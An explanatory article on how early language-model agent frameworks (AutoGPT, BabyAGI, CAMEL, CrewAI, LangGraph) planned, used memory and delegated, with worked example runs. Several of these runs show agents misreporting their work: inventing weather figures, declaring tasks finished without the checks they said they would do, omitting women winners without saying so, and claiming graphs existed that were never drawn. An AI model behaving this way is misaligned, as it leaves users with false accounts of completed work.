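# AutoGPT, BabyAGI, CAMEL, CrewAI and LangGraph: how early language-model agent frameworks planned, delegated and fell short on coordination

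## What is an agent framework, and what problem were these five meant to solve?

AutoGPT, BabyAGI, CAMEL, CrewAI and LangGraph are open-source projects, released between March 2023 and January 2024, that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model, such as the OpenAI model GPT-4 that AutoGPT used, is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually call the five projects agent frameworks, meaning software that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines the model's next input.

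The term "agent framework" covers different kinds of project. AutoGPT and BabyAGI began as programs that a user could start with a goal and leave running. Academic researchers released CAMEL with a paper and datasets. CrewAI and LangGraph are libraries of components from which a programmer builds an agent. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) compare 22 such systems in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* and reserve the term for toolkits with reusable parts and built-in coordination and memory. By that standard BabyAGI, a script of 140 lines, barely qualifies. All five addressed the same need, though. Before these toolkits existed, as Rasheed and colleagues note, anyone who wanted an agent had to write the control logic, record-keeping and message-passing from scratch.

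### What one call to a language model can do

In a single call, software sends the model a piece of text, the prompt, and the model returns a continuation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the model's task as generating text that fits the distribution of its training data, given the prompt and whatever the user has added. A chatbot is already a thin layer of software over this. The software keeps a transcript, adds the user's latest words, has the model continue it, and strips out the speaker labels before showing the reply. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to send the earlier conversation again each time.

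A language model on its own can only produce text. That is enough to answer a question from what it absorbed in training, but not to find out what five competitors charge and write a report on it. Such a goal needs current facts, files on a disk and a record of what is already done, so somebody has to act on the model's text and return the result. In early 2023 that was usually the user. The *CAMEL* paper (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) took this dependence as its starting problem, stating that the success of chat models "heavily relies on human input to guide the conversation" and that providing this input can be hard and slow. BabyAGI had a similar origin. According to Fortune (2023), its creator, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, had noticed people trying to use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder".

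The software needs tools and memory to take over the person's part. LangChain, the company whose open-source toolkit CrewAI and LangGraph were both built on, describes how these components fit together. A tool is a function that the software can run at the model's request, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file editor. The prompt describes the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request, the software runs the tool and inserts the result into the next prompt.

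Memory is harder because a model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, known as its context window. LangChain's earlier agents passed the full list of previous steps into every call. LangChain judged this no longer feasible for the long, open-ended runs that AutoGPT aimed at. AutoGPT and BabyAGI instead used retrieval memory, in which the software stores past text and fetches only the entries most relevant to the next call. It converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before the next call, it embeds a description of the current situation and fetches the entries with the closest embeddings. This keeps the prompt short, but the model sees only what the search returns, and an important earlier step may not resemble the query.

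### The ReAct cycle

Within weeks of the appearance of AutoGPT, BabyAGI and CAMEL, LangChain explained what was new in each by comparing it with an older algorithm called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google had proposed it the year before in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought and then an action, the software carries out the action and returns an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. This cycle is the basic form of the agent loop.

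One of the paper's example questions asks which magazine was started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The model can request three actions. Search returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if no page has that name. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase. Finish submits an answer. A run then goes like this:

1. The software sends the question, along with a few worked examples. The model writes a thought, to the effect that it needs the starting dates of both magazines, and then an action: search for Arthur's Magazine.
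2. The software queries Wikipedia and adds the result to the text as an observation. Arthur's Magazine was a Philadelphia periodical that ran from 1844 to 1846.
3. The software calls the model again with everything so far. The model notes the year 1844 and requests a search for First for Women. The observation gives a starting date of 1989.
4. On the third call the model compares the two years and requests the finish action with "Arthur's Magazine". The software ends the loop.

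The software has to stop the model after each action, because otherwise the model will keep generating text and write an invented observation. In *CrewAI Unleashed*, CrewAI's creator, João Moura, later advised people running small models to make the word "Observation" a stop signal.

Formally, at step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the next action. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought âₜ is an action in L. It only lengthens the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), which influences what the model writes next. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

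ReAct helped more on some benchmarks than others. With Google's PaLM-540B model, it answered 27.4% of questions exactly on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, compared with 29.4% for reasoning without tools and 25.7% for using tools without writing thoughts. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9%, reasoning alone 56.3% and tools alone 58.9%. The lead over tools alone was much wider in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where ReAct succeeded in 71% of games with its best set of prompts and the version without thoughts in 45%.

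Yao and colleagues also examined 200 HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, but none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and disrupted the model's reasoning.

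Later work disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. This weakens the case for thoughts more than the case for the loop, since an agent in a game has to see the effect of its last move whether or not it writes out a thought. AutoGPT users who set their own goals had no near-identical solved examples to put in the prompt, so there was little reason to expect ReAct's benchmark scores to carry over. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on language models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the ReAct cycle in the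 same form.

### Planning, delegation and feedback

Task decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller tasks. The magazine question splits into two searches and a comparison, and in ReAct the model can split it this way within a thought. A framework can also make decomposition a separate step that produces a written list of tasks.

Delegation means handing a task from one agent to another, along with some information about it. Much of the difficulty lies in passing on the right information. Suppose one agent asks another to "find out about First for Women" but leaves out the original question. The second agent may return a good summary of the magazine's contents without the date the first agent needed.

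Orchestration is deciding which task or agent runs next, and when to stop. ReAct leaves almost all of this to the model, and the software mainly limits the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues combined ReAct with a fallback method, they set the limit at seven steps for HotpotQA after finding that more did not help.

The early frameworks are often criticized for working in a straight line and lacking feedback, which are separate problems. Linear execution means running tasks one at a time in a single sequence, with no branching, parallel work or planned return to an earlier step. For example, a program that searches for one magazine, then the other, then compares the dates is linear. It would not be linear if it ran both searches at once or had a rule for rewording and retrying a failed search. In a feedback loop, the result of a step can change later steps or cause that step to be redone.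 A program can take one step at a time and still have feedback, as ReAct does whenever an observation changes the next action.

LangChain's launch post, *LangGraph* (2024), shows why an application might need a loop. Many applications fetch documents and pass them to a model, which writes an answer. If the sequence is fixed, the model writes an answer even when the documents are useless. With a loop, it can judge the results poor and send a second, more refined query.

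Feedback also differs in where its information comes from, and four sources need keeping apart:

- Tool results bring in something from outside the model, which makes them external feedback. In another of the ReAct examples, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page with that title and returns a list of similar ones; the next action searches for the film of that name. A test result or a person's correction is external too. Yao and colleagues turned one failing ALFWorld run into a success by deleting an invented sentence from a thought and adding hints to a later one.
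- Self-critique is a model's judgement of its own output, with no new outside information. It may catch a comparison made the wrong way round. It is much less likely to catch a wrong starting date, unless the right one was in the training data.
- Comments from another agent can be either of the above. The second agent is often the same model with a different role prompt, that is, instructions that tell it which job or persona to take on. If that agent has run its own search, its comments carry new evidence. If it has only read the draft, they are close to self-critique.
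- Lessons kept between runs affect what the system does the next time it starts. They need storage that outlasts the run, and also some step that works out what was worth learning. A log of past actions is only raw material for this.

For the last of these, the closest example among the projects that LangChain reviewed in 2023 was Generative Agents, a simulation with 25 characters. Its software periodically had the model write generalisations from recent events, and later retrieved them along with ordinary memories. These generalisations guided the characters as the simulation continued, but that still falls short of an agent that does a job better because it failed at it before.

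### From the first projects to the second generation

The first three projects came out within ten days of one another, and the other two followed the next winter:

- March 21, 2023: the first release of the CAMEL library, according to the project's own news list. CAMEL (2023) dates its first datasets to April 2.
- March 28, 2023: Nakajima shares a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" on Twitter. BabyAGI is a pared-down version of that program.
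- March 30, 2023: Toran Bruce Richards uploads AutoGPT to the code-hosting site GitHub, as Fortune reported. The project's early description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents it as an experiment in having GPT-4 pursue any goal a user sets.
- December 2023: Moura introduces CrewAI to a wider audience on LangChain's blog. The code repository goes back to October 27, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.
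- January 17, 2024: LangChain publishes its launch post for LangGraph.

CrewAI and LangGraph are a second generation, written after the first projects had shown their faults. LangChain explicitly connects LangGraph to AutoGPT. It describes the simplest agent as a loop that calls the model, takes the chosen action and repeats, and says this logic made AutoGPT famous. It also calls this design the most ambitious, because the model makes nearly every decision. Companies that tried to put agents into production often wanted more control, for example to run a particular tool first every time or to use different prompts at different stages. Campos (2025), in *Building LangGraph*, adds that LangGraph's design drew on feedback about LangChain's earlier toolkit.

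CrewAI was less clearly a response to AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which its early documentation does not mention. That documentation compares CrewAI with two other multi-agent systems, criticizing AutoGen for having no built-in concept of a process and ChatDev for having one that was too rigid. Each CrewAI agent was still essentially a LangChain agent with a modified ReAct parser, as Moura explained, so CrewAI's additions to the basic loop were the roles, the tasks and the order of work. CrewAI and LangGraph both moved part of the orchestration out of the model and into code that a developer writes. In CrewAI's first versions, the developer lists the tasks and the software runs them in that order. In LangGraph, the developer defines the permitted paths between steps, including paths back to earlier steps.

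## How did AutoGPT turn a goal into a series of actions?

AutoGPT ran on one long prompt and one loop. The user first entered a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. The software then called the model repeatedly, and each reply had to contain one command for the software to carry out. The program never drew up a full list of tasks to work through, so the model chose the actions one at a time.

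### The prompt

Weng (2023) reprints the system prompt from that spring, the standing instructions that the software put at the start of every call. It opened with the agent's name and role, followed by an instruction to make all decisions "independently without seeking user assistance". The user's goals came next, then a list of constraints. One constraint gave a limit of about 4,000 words for short-term memory and advised saving important information to files immediately.

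After the constraints, the prompt listed twenty commands, which LangChain calls tools. Most were for ordinary computer work: searching Google, browsing a website, reading and writing files, copying a code repository, writing tests, running a Python program, generating an image, and sending a tweet. Four managed sub-agents, one did nothing, and one declared the task complete and shut the program down. Later in the prompt, the model was told that it should constantly criticize itself and that every command has a cost.

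The prompt ended with an instruction to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The first group of fields held the model's thoughts: a main thought, the reasoning behind it, a short bulleted plan, a criticism of its own approach and a summary to read aloud to the user. The command and its arguments came last.

The order of these fields matters because a model writes from beginning to end, so a plan or criticism can influence a command only if it comes first. In an early version of the code, for an agent named "Entrepreneur-GTP" whose main goal was to increase its net worth, the command came before the thoughts, so any self-criticism came too late to affect the current step. AutoGPT later put the thoughts first, as ReAct does.

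### One cycle of the loop

In the April 2023 code, a cycle had five steps:

1. The software assembled the prompt. After the system prompt it added the date and time, some retrieved memories and as many recent messages as would fit. The last line was an instruction to determine the next command. A comment in the code explains this placement: the material in between could distract the model from the job of choosing one.
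2. The model replied, and the software tried to repair the JSON if it was malformed. Weng notes that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with the format of replies. The programmers even kept a short list of command names that models tended to invent, so that "search" would run the Google command and "create_file" would write a file.
3. The software displayed the thoughts and the proposed command, then waited for the user.
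4. If the user approved, the software ran the command and turned the output into text. Error messages went through the same way. An unknown command produced a message referring the model back to the list.
5. The software stored the reply, the result and the user's input as one memory entry, added the result to the message history and started again.

AutoGPT's loop was the ReAct cycle with a stricter reply format and more supporting software. AutoGPT returned the result of each command to the model, so the model had external feedback at every step, whether or not it made much use of it.

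LangChain's *AutoGPT*, a re-implementation that kept the prompt almost word for word, includes a complete short run. The goal was to write a weather report for San Francisco on April 18, 2023. On the first call, the model planned to look up the weather and then write the report, and it requested a search. The search result gave 54°F and sunny. On the second call, the model wrote the report to a file, and on the third it signaled that the task was finished. All three calls began within 27 seconds.

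The report forecast a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, none of which appears in the search result. In the same reply, the model wrote in the criticism field that it needed to make sure the report was accurate. On the last call, it wrote that it needed to check that all objectives were complete before using the finish command, but it issued that command in the same reply. The model wrote the kind of self-criticism the format required but did not carry out either check.

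### Memory

AutoGPT used retrieval memory to work around the limited context window. *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT* (Abid) preserves a copy of the spring code with its default settings. The main loop used the "fast" model, GPT-3.5, with a limit of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 3,000 English words. Although the project was advertised as driven by GPT-4, in this version GPT-3.5 chose the commands unless the user changed the settings.

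The software reserved 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens for the reply, leaving 3,000 for everything it sent. It then used the text of the last nine messages to search the memory store and fetched the ten most similar entries. If the system prompt, the date and these entries totaled more than 2,500 tokens, it dropped entries until the total was within that limit. That could leave about 500 tokens, or 375 words, for recent messages and the closing instruction.

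The software added recent messages starting with the newest, and stopped at the first one that was too long to fit. So if the latest command had returned a long result, the model might receive no recent messages. That result could then reach the model only through the memory search, and a long memory entry could also be left out because of its length.

The search query was another weakness. It consisted of what the agent had just been doing, so the search favored entries that resembled recent activity over entries useful for the next step. The entries also shared a lot of boilerplate. For example, when a user approved a command, the software saved the phrase "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" as human feedback. This repeated text probably made steps harder to distinguish in the search.

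The weather run shows some of these effects on a small scale. On the second call, the search for San Francisco's weather appears twice in the prompt, once as a memory and once in the recent history. On the third call, the memories list the file write before the search, although the search happened first, and the only recent message is the confirmation that the file was written. The model could easily work out what had happened when there were only two past steps, but it would have been much harder with forty.

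Memory also did little to help later runs. AutoGPT stored its memory in a local file by default, and Significant Gravitas explains that it wiped the memory at startup unless the user had chosen Redis, one of several supported databases. Users could load documents into memory before or during a run, but these provided background information, not lessons from earlier failures. Files the agent had written stayed on disk, but the agent would have to find and read them in a new run.

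### Approval and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT paused before every command. The user could type "y" to approve it, "y" with a number to approve that many commands in a row, or "n" to quit. AutoGPT treated any other input as feedback, skipping the command and adding the user's comment to the history in place of a result so the model could respond to it on the next call.

This seems inconsistent with a prompt that twice ruled out user assistance. Although the user could correct the agent, it had no command for asking the user a question. If a goal was ambiguous, the model had to guess, and the user had to notice a wrong guess from the proposed command.

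Continuous mode removed the pause. Significant Gravitas advised against it and warned that it could cause the agent to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could set a maximum number of cycles. The default settings blocked commands to the computer's operating system and confined file operations to one folder, which limited the damage a bad command could do but did not limit wasted effort.

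### How the agent came to repeat itself

AutoGPT's best-known fault was repetition. A second published run, LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times*, shows a mild case. The run used GPT-4, and its goal was to produce a table of the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years ending in 2022, with the winners' names and countries.

| Step | Command | What happened |
|---|---|---|
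| 1 | Web search | The model judged the results not specific enough |
| 2 | Web search | The thought called for reading a web page, but the command was another search |
| 3 | Read a web page | The model queried a list of past winners |
| 4 | Write a file | Four rows, for 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 |
| 5 | Write a file | The same four rows under a different file name |
| 6 | Write a file | A third file, now with a row for the canceled 2020 race |
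| 7 | Process the file | The tool displayed the table |
| 8 | Process the file | The same instruction and the same table |
| 9 | Finish | The model declared the task complete |

The agent recovered from a poor search, and the third file was better than the first two. But it wrote nearly the same table three times and displayed it twice. Its thoughts at steps 5 and 6 both begin with the statement that it has the data and needs to make a table next, as if step 4 had not happened.

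One likely reason is that the model could no longer see its earlier messages. LangChain printed only the replies for this run, so it is impossible to tell which messages the model still had. In the weather run, however, the same file-writing tool confirmed only that the file had been written, without giving its name or contents. If the model saw only a confirmation like that, it would have had little evidence that the table already existed. AutoGPT's developers also attributed the endless loops to poor memory. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the finite context window could make the agent "go off the rails".

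But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the ReAct runs that got stuck repeating themselves were short enough for the model to have the full record. AutoGPT also had no separate record of progress. The model wrote the plan afresh in each reply, and the software only displayed it. No code marked items as done, so a finished item could reappear in the next plan.

Nothing outside the model checked the work either. Seven of the nine replies in the marathon run have "None" in the criticism field, including those that repeated an earlier step. The final table lists only the men's winners, although the request did not exclude women, and the agent finished without mentioning the omission. An independent check would have needed a test of the result, such as a person's approval or a rule for what a complete table must contain.

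The stopping rule had the same weakness. A run ended when the model chose the completion command, the user quit or the program reached a cycle limit. The software accepted the command at once and ignored the reason the model had to give with it, so the model could stop too early as well as too late.

Reflexion, a research system from the same spring, already had a simple safeguard against some of this. As Weng describes it, the system could abandon an attempt when a series of identical actions produced identical results, then add a written reflection to its memory for the next try. Such a rule might have caught the second display of the marathon table, but it would have missed the three files because each command differed slightly from the last.

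### Sub-agents

AutoGPT's prompt listed "GPT-3.5 powered Agents for delegation of simple tasks". To create one of these sub-agents, the main model supplied a name, a short task description and a prompt. The software opened a new conversation with GPT-3.5, gave it the name and had it reply "Acknowledged". It then sent the prompt and returned the answer to the main loop as the command's result. The main model could use other commands to message an existing sub-agent, list the sub-agents or delete one.

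These sub-agents were much simpler than the agent that created them. They could not run commands, had no access to the memory store and did not run in a loop. Each answered one message at a time while the main loop waited, so no work happened in parallel.

The code also gave each sub-agent very little information. It sent the prompt but not the task description, which only labeled the sub-agent in a list. If the main model asked a sub-agent to compare three products but left the prices out of the prompt, the sub-agent had no way to look them up. The code never trimmed a sub-agent's conversation as it grew, and a comment in the code lists the missing limit as something still to fix.

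Such delegation could be useful for self-contained jobs like rewriting a paragraph, but it did not give the main agent an independent check on its progress, because a sub-agent had only the information the main model passed to it. The marathon run used a more capable arrangement that LangChain had added. Its table-processing tool launched a small agent that could run Python on the file, so it at least had access to the data.

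### Cost and early reviews

Every cycle sent the system prompt again, along with memories and recent history, and OpenAI charged for all of it. Analytics India Magazine gave the price of GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window as $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. As an illustration, take a step with 6,000 tokens in and 500 out:

6 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.18 + $0.03 = $0.21

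A task of 50 such steps would cost $10.50. At this rate, the nine steps of the marathon run would cost $1.89, including $0.63 for the two superseded files and the second display. Actual costs varied widely. A 6,000-token prompt assumes that the user had chosen GPT-4 and raised the default limit; with 3,000-token prompts, the same 50 steps would cost $6.00. Tools could also add to the cost by making their own model calls, for instance to summarize a web page. Still, the estimate is close to the amount in one user's complaint, quoted by the magazine, that AutoGPT "just wasted $10 of API access".

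Public interest was high despite the price. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, counted 44,000 stars within seven days on GitHub, where users star projects they like. He concluded that the project's limitations made it unsuitable for real-world applications. Significant Gravitas also warned that it might perform poorly in complex business settings, and invited users to share their results if it did well.

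Journalists who tried AutoGPT that April had mixed impressions. Will Knight of Wired asked it for a public figure's email address, and it didn't find the right one. Avram Piltch wrote in Tom's Hardware that it "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it didn't ask what the user wanted or allow corrections along the way. He was right that it didn't ask, but his complaint about corrections fits continuous mode better than the default mode, in which users could type a correction before any command if they read every step. Piltch still saw a lot of potential in such tools and expected better models to improve them.

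A review in early May gives some support to that expectation. James Dolan of the website MakeUseOf had AutoGPT research the best laptops with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got a more comprehensive report with GPT-4. One task per reviewer is too little to estimate how often AutoGPT succeeded, but the results suggest that a plausible report was easier to get than a specific, checkable fact.

### One loop or three agents?

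Some accounts describe AutoGPT's design quite differently. Thorsten Händler's October 2023 taxonomy of multi-agent systems describes separate agents for creating, prioritizing and executing tasks. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* lists task creation, prioritization and execution as successive stages of its workflow, and the consultancy ML6 describes an "Execution Agent" that handles each task. These descriptions closely match BabyAGI, which kept a task list and used separate prompts to add tasks, reorder them and carry out the first one.

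AutoGPT's spring 2023 code does not contain these agents. In the copy that Abid published, the agents folder has two working files, one for the main loop and one that keeps track of the optional sub-agents. The loop sends one kind of prompt and reads one command from the reply. The code has no task queue and never calls the model to put tasks in order. LangChain drew the same distinction in April 2023, writing that AutoGPT plans one step ahead at a time while BabyAGI plans a sequence of actions.

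The three-agent description is wrong about AutoGPT's software, though it captures some of its behavior. The model broke goals into smaller steps, and the plan field often listed them in a sensible order. But the priorities existed only in the text of the latest reply, so a programmer had no task queue in which to find and delete a duplicate.

### From agent to platform

The developers later removed much of the original memory system. AutoGPT's *Memory*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that changes to the memory code had broken support for the four external databases, Pinecone, Milvus, Redis and Weaviate, and that the project had dropped all of them. The page still contains outdated instructions for using Redis. A plain file on disk remained as an option. Losing the databases probably mattered little for a typical run, because fifty cycles produce fifty step entries plus some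 pieces of web pages, and an ordinary program can search that many without a specialized database.

Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, and the project gradually moved away from the single loop. According to the change history in AutoGPT's *Agents*, the developers reorganized the repository on September 20, 2024. They renamed the original program "original_autogpt", which is now in a folder called "classic", and gave the name "autogpt_platform" to a newer product with its own visual builder and server.

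On the newer platform, a user builds an agent by connecting blocks, each of which performs one action, such as fetching data or calling a model. The connections determine which block runs next. A model can still make decisions inside a block, but it no longer has to plan the whole sequence of actions from a list of goals. CrewAI and LangGraph had made a similar change the previous winter.

The platform is now the main product. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* entry, stored in May 2026, describes it as a way to build and run "continuous AI agents that automate complex workflows", with a free version that users can host themselves. The entry also lists 178,271 stars and 69 releases. AutoGPT still hosts documentation for the classic agent, which includes a setting that restricts the program to GPT-3.5.

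## How did BabyAGI plan with a task list?

BabyAGI kept its plan in a list outside the model and had the model revise that list after every task. A user could watch the plan change on the screen. AutoGPT, by contrast, chose one command at a time.

The BabyAGI script was only 140 lines long, of which 105 were code and the rest were comments and blanks, according to Nakajima's README from April 2023. The README survives in papiguy's *babyagi*, a copy of the project.

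### The loop and its three prompts

The user supplied an objective and a first task, usually something like "Develop a task list". Each pass through the loop then had five steps:

1. The software removed the first task from the list.
2. It sent the model that task, the objective and the names of up to five finished tasks. The model's reply counted as the result.
3. It stored the result in Pinecone, a database that searches by embedding.
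4. It sent the model the result and the unfinished tasks, and added the new tasks from the reply to the end of the list.
5. It sent the model the whole list to reorder, then returned to step 1.

The code assigns steps 2, 4 and 5 to an "execution agent", a "task creation agent" and a "prioritization agent". All three were prompts to the same model. Scrapbox's *BabyAGI* reproduces the wording from that spring, which comes to only a few sentences per prompt:

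- The execution prompt told the model that it was an AI performing one task toward the objective, and that it should take the finished tasks into account.
- The task creation prompt gave the objective, the last task, its result and the unfinished tasks. It asked for new tasks that did not overlap with the unfinished ones.
- The prioritization prompt asked the model to clean up the formatting of the list and reorder it with the objective in mind. It also told the model not to remove any tasks.

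Each task took three model calls, two of them for managing the list. Ten tasks took 30 calls, plus the calls that created embeddings.

BabyAGI revised its plan after every task, so a surprising result could change everything still on the list. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* leaves out steps 4 and 5 when it describes BabyAGI as planning a whole sequence at once and then acting on it. Revising the plan after each result made BabyAGI a full feedback loop, but the results rarely contained new information because Nakajima's script had no tools. The original did not execute its responses, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, although other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which contains a re-implementation with nearly the same prompts, introduces BabyAGI as an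 agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

### A weather report without weather data

LangChain tested its version with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today" and a limit of three tasks. The model had no search tool or other source of weather data.

| Task | Result | Tasks on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make a todo list | Four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report | 5 |
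| Gather data on the expected temperature range | A low of 55°F and a high of 68°F | 9 |
| Check the current weather conditions | About 65°F and clear, with an expected range of 60 to 70°F | Not shown |

The model's output described data gathered for both forecasts, but the model had made up the forecasts, and they were inconsistent with each other. The run reached its limit after nine calls without producing a report. AutoGPT had written a report on the same subject in three calls, though it also made up some of the figures.

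The model made up a forecast because it had no tool. A second LangChain guide, for the JavaScript version (LangChain's *BabyAGI*), shows a run with the same objective, also without tools. When asked to check the temperature, the model responded that it would use an online weather service but gave no temperature. On the next task, it reported a UV index of 5. LangChain attributes the lack of concrete results to the missing tools.

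The two forecasts disagreed for a different reason, which is that the prompt for the third task left out the result of the second. After the second task, the software stored the text of the forecast in its database, with the task's name attached as a label. Before the third task, it searched the database and copied only the labels of the two finished tasks into the prompt. The prompt therefore showed that an earlier task had covered the temperature range, but not that the answer was 55 to 68. If it had included those figures, the model would probably have repeated them and the forecasts would have matched, though both would still have been made up.

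This is a delegation problem like the one in the magazine example, because the agent doing the work did not get the information it needed. The task creation prompt, however, included the full text of the latest result, and the model used the forecast in it to propose more tasks. One was to compare the expected temperature range with the historical average. The model would have had to do this without seeing the expected range, since the execution prompt would again have contained only the names of earlier tasks.

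### Did Nakajima's original do the same?

Nakajima's own script had the same fault. In *babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*, a Korean walk-through from May 2023, hskimim (2023) added a comment to the code noting that the search returns the task itself and not its result. The walk-through also prints two prompts from a run whose objective was to solve world hunger. The second lists "Develop a task list" as a completed task but does not include the list.

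A later version of the script still returned only task names. Aliyun's *剖析BabyAGI*, a tutorial that reproduces this version in simplified form, asks whether returning the results would have been more suitable. A developer on a LlamaIndex forum noticed that the original script saved a second copy of each result beside the task's name but never used it (LlamaIndex's *agents task indexes*).

The earliest version may have passed on even less. A Scala translation by waynejo, *babyagi_scala*, fetches the names of finished tasks but leaves them out of the execution prompt. Scrapbox's copy of the prompts includes the names, so the omission could be either Nakajima's or the translator's.

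Nakajima does not explain this choice in any of these sources. The developer on the LlamaIndex forum guessed that the names of completed tasks were included to prevent repeated work. But the execution prompt was a poor place for them, because the model could not choose a different task at that point. The task creation prompt, where the model could have avoided a repeat, listed only unfinished tasks.

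Limited space may have been another reason. By May 2023 the script allowed 4,000 tokens for each call and reserved 2,000 of them for the reply, which left 2,000 for the prompt. Five results of the maximum length would have come to 10,000 tokens. The script shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, where the execution prompt gave the current task, so pasting in full results could have removed the task itself. A fix would have needed to summarize the results or select only the relevant ones.

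The search was badly suited to finding the earlier results that a task depended on, because its query was always the overall objective, whatever the current task was. For example, a task about rainfall and a task about publishing the report would retrieve the same five entries. Once the database held more than five results, a new one could enter the selection only if it was closer to the objective than one of the five already there. hskimim interpreted the fixed query as a way to keep the user's intention constant throughout the run, and it may have done that.

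### Why the list kept growing

In the weather run, the list went from one task to five and then to nine. The software removed one task on each pass, and the model added five. If the model adds m tasks every time, the length of the list after n tasks is:

Lₙ = 1 + n(m − 1)

With m = 5, the list reaches 41 tasks after ten passes and 30 model calls. Even if the model then stopped adding tasks, clearing the list would take another 123 calls. The list stays the same length if the model adds an average of one task per pass, and shrinks only if the average is lower.

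The growth also pushed back the work the user had asked for. Creating the weather report was third on the list of five tasks but eighth on the list of nine. Reordering did correct one mistake, since the first list had put checking the current weather after writing the report and the second moved it to the front. But most of the new tasks were for gathering or comparing data, which sensibly came before writing, so the report stayed near the bottom as long as the model kept adding such tasks. One new task, determining the probability of precipitation, was unnecessary because the list already had a task to collect data on expected precipitation.

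A constant m is a simplification. LangChain's JavaScript guide includes a run of ten tasks, this time with a search tool, in which the list had these lengths before each task:

1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 6

The list did not grow without limit in this run, partly because of a fault. Some lists end mid-sentence, one with "Compare the forecast", which suggests that the reply reached a length limit and the rest of the plan was lost. The list also fell from eight tasks to six after the model had completed only one. The prompt included an instruction not to remove tasks, but no code checked whether the model had followed it. The software replaced the old list with whatever the model returned, so any task missing from the reply disappeared.

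### No test for completion

In the same ten-task run, the user had asked for a short weather report. The first task was "Make a todo list", but the model instead reported sunny weather, 70°F, with light winds and low humidity. That was close to a complete answer, but BabyAGI's loop continued through nine more tasks.

Two of these tasks called for graphs, which the available tools could not draw. For one, the model returned a sentence describing a graph, and for the other it wrote that the data "can be seen in the graph created". The software accepted both replies and moved on. BabyAGI also researched the average wind speed over the past month twice, getting 3.2 meters per second and then 2.7. The search tool provided external feedback, but that feedback could not show whether a task was finished or had already been done.

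Aliyun's tutorial reports similar behavior from Nakajima's code. When asked what had happened on this day in history, the program answered satisfactorily on the first task after planning, then kept creating tasks. In another run, the objective was to find what day of the week the singer Jay Chou was born. The model put the tasks in an unreliable order, and the next task produced an invented answer. The writer used a debugger to pause the script at every function, and advised readers not to run it freely because of the possible cost.

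Nakajima's script stopped on its own only when the task list was empty. In LangChain's Python version, even an empty list did not end the loop, so the user had to set a maximum number of passes. The list could empty only if the model stopped proposing tasks, but the May 2023 prompt gave it no way to answer that there were none. hskimim expected the model to propose fewer tasks as it ran out of ones that did not overlap, but thought this would take many passes and recommended setting a limit.

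A later version of the prompt, reprinted in *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, let the model write "There are no tasks to add at this time" when it had nothing to add, and the software left this line out of the new list. This removed one cause of endless growth, but the loop would still work through every remaining task. No prompt had the model check whether the objective had been met, and no single call included all the results needed to judge this.

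### What the later variants repaired

Developers soon modified the script. One version, BabyBeeAGI, used GPT-4 and combined several functions into one larger task management prompt. E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion* reports more comprehensive analysis, but also slower processing and occasional errors. AI Agent Store's *Agentic AI Comparison* lists web scraping and optional web search among BabyBeeAGI's tools, so it could look up a forecast instead of making one up.

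Nakajima's BabyCatAGI made more fundamental changes in about 300 lines of code. According to E2B, it created the task list once, at the start, and then worked through it. Tasks could depend on other tasks, and the program used these dependencies to fetch the relevant results. A search tool found web pages and extracted information from them. At the end, the program combined the results into a summary report.

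This design could help with the weather objective. Suppose the first plan has three tasks: find the temperature forecast, find the chance of rain, and write the report using both. The third task depends on the first two, so the software gives the model their results when it writes the report. The software doesn't have to use embedding similarity to pick out relevant earlier work. Because the list can't grow, the run ends after the third task. According to AI Agent Store, a task could have several dependencies, and the program kept all the outputs in a local array, a list in the computer's memory.

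Planning once also reduced the number of calls. The original made 15 calls for five tasks. For the same number, BabyCatAGI made one call to plan, at least one for each task and perhaps one more for the summary. Its search tool also made calls, so the reduction depended on how much searching the tasks required.

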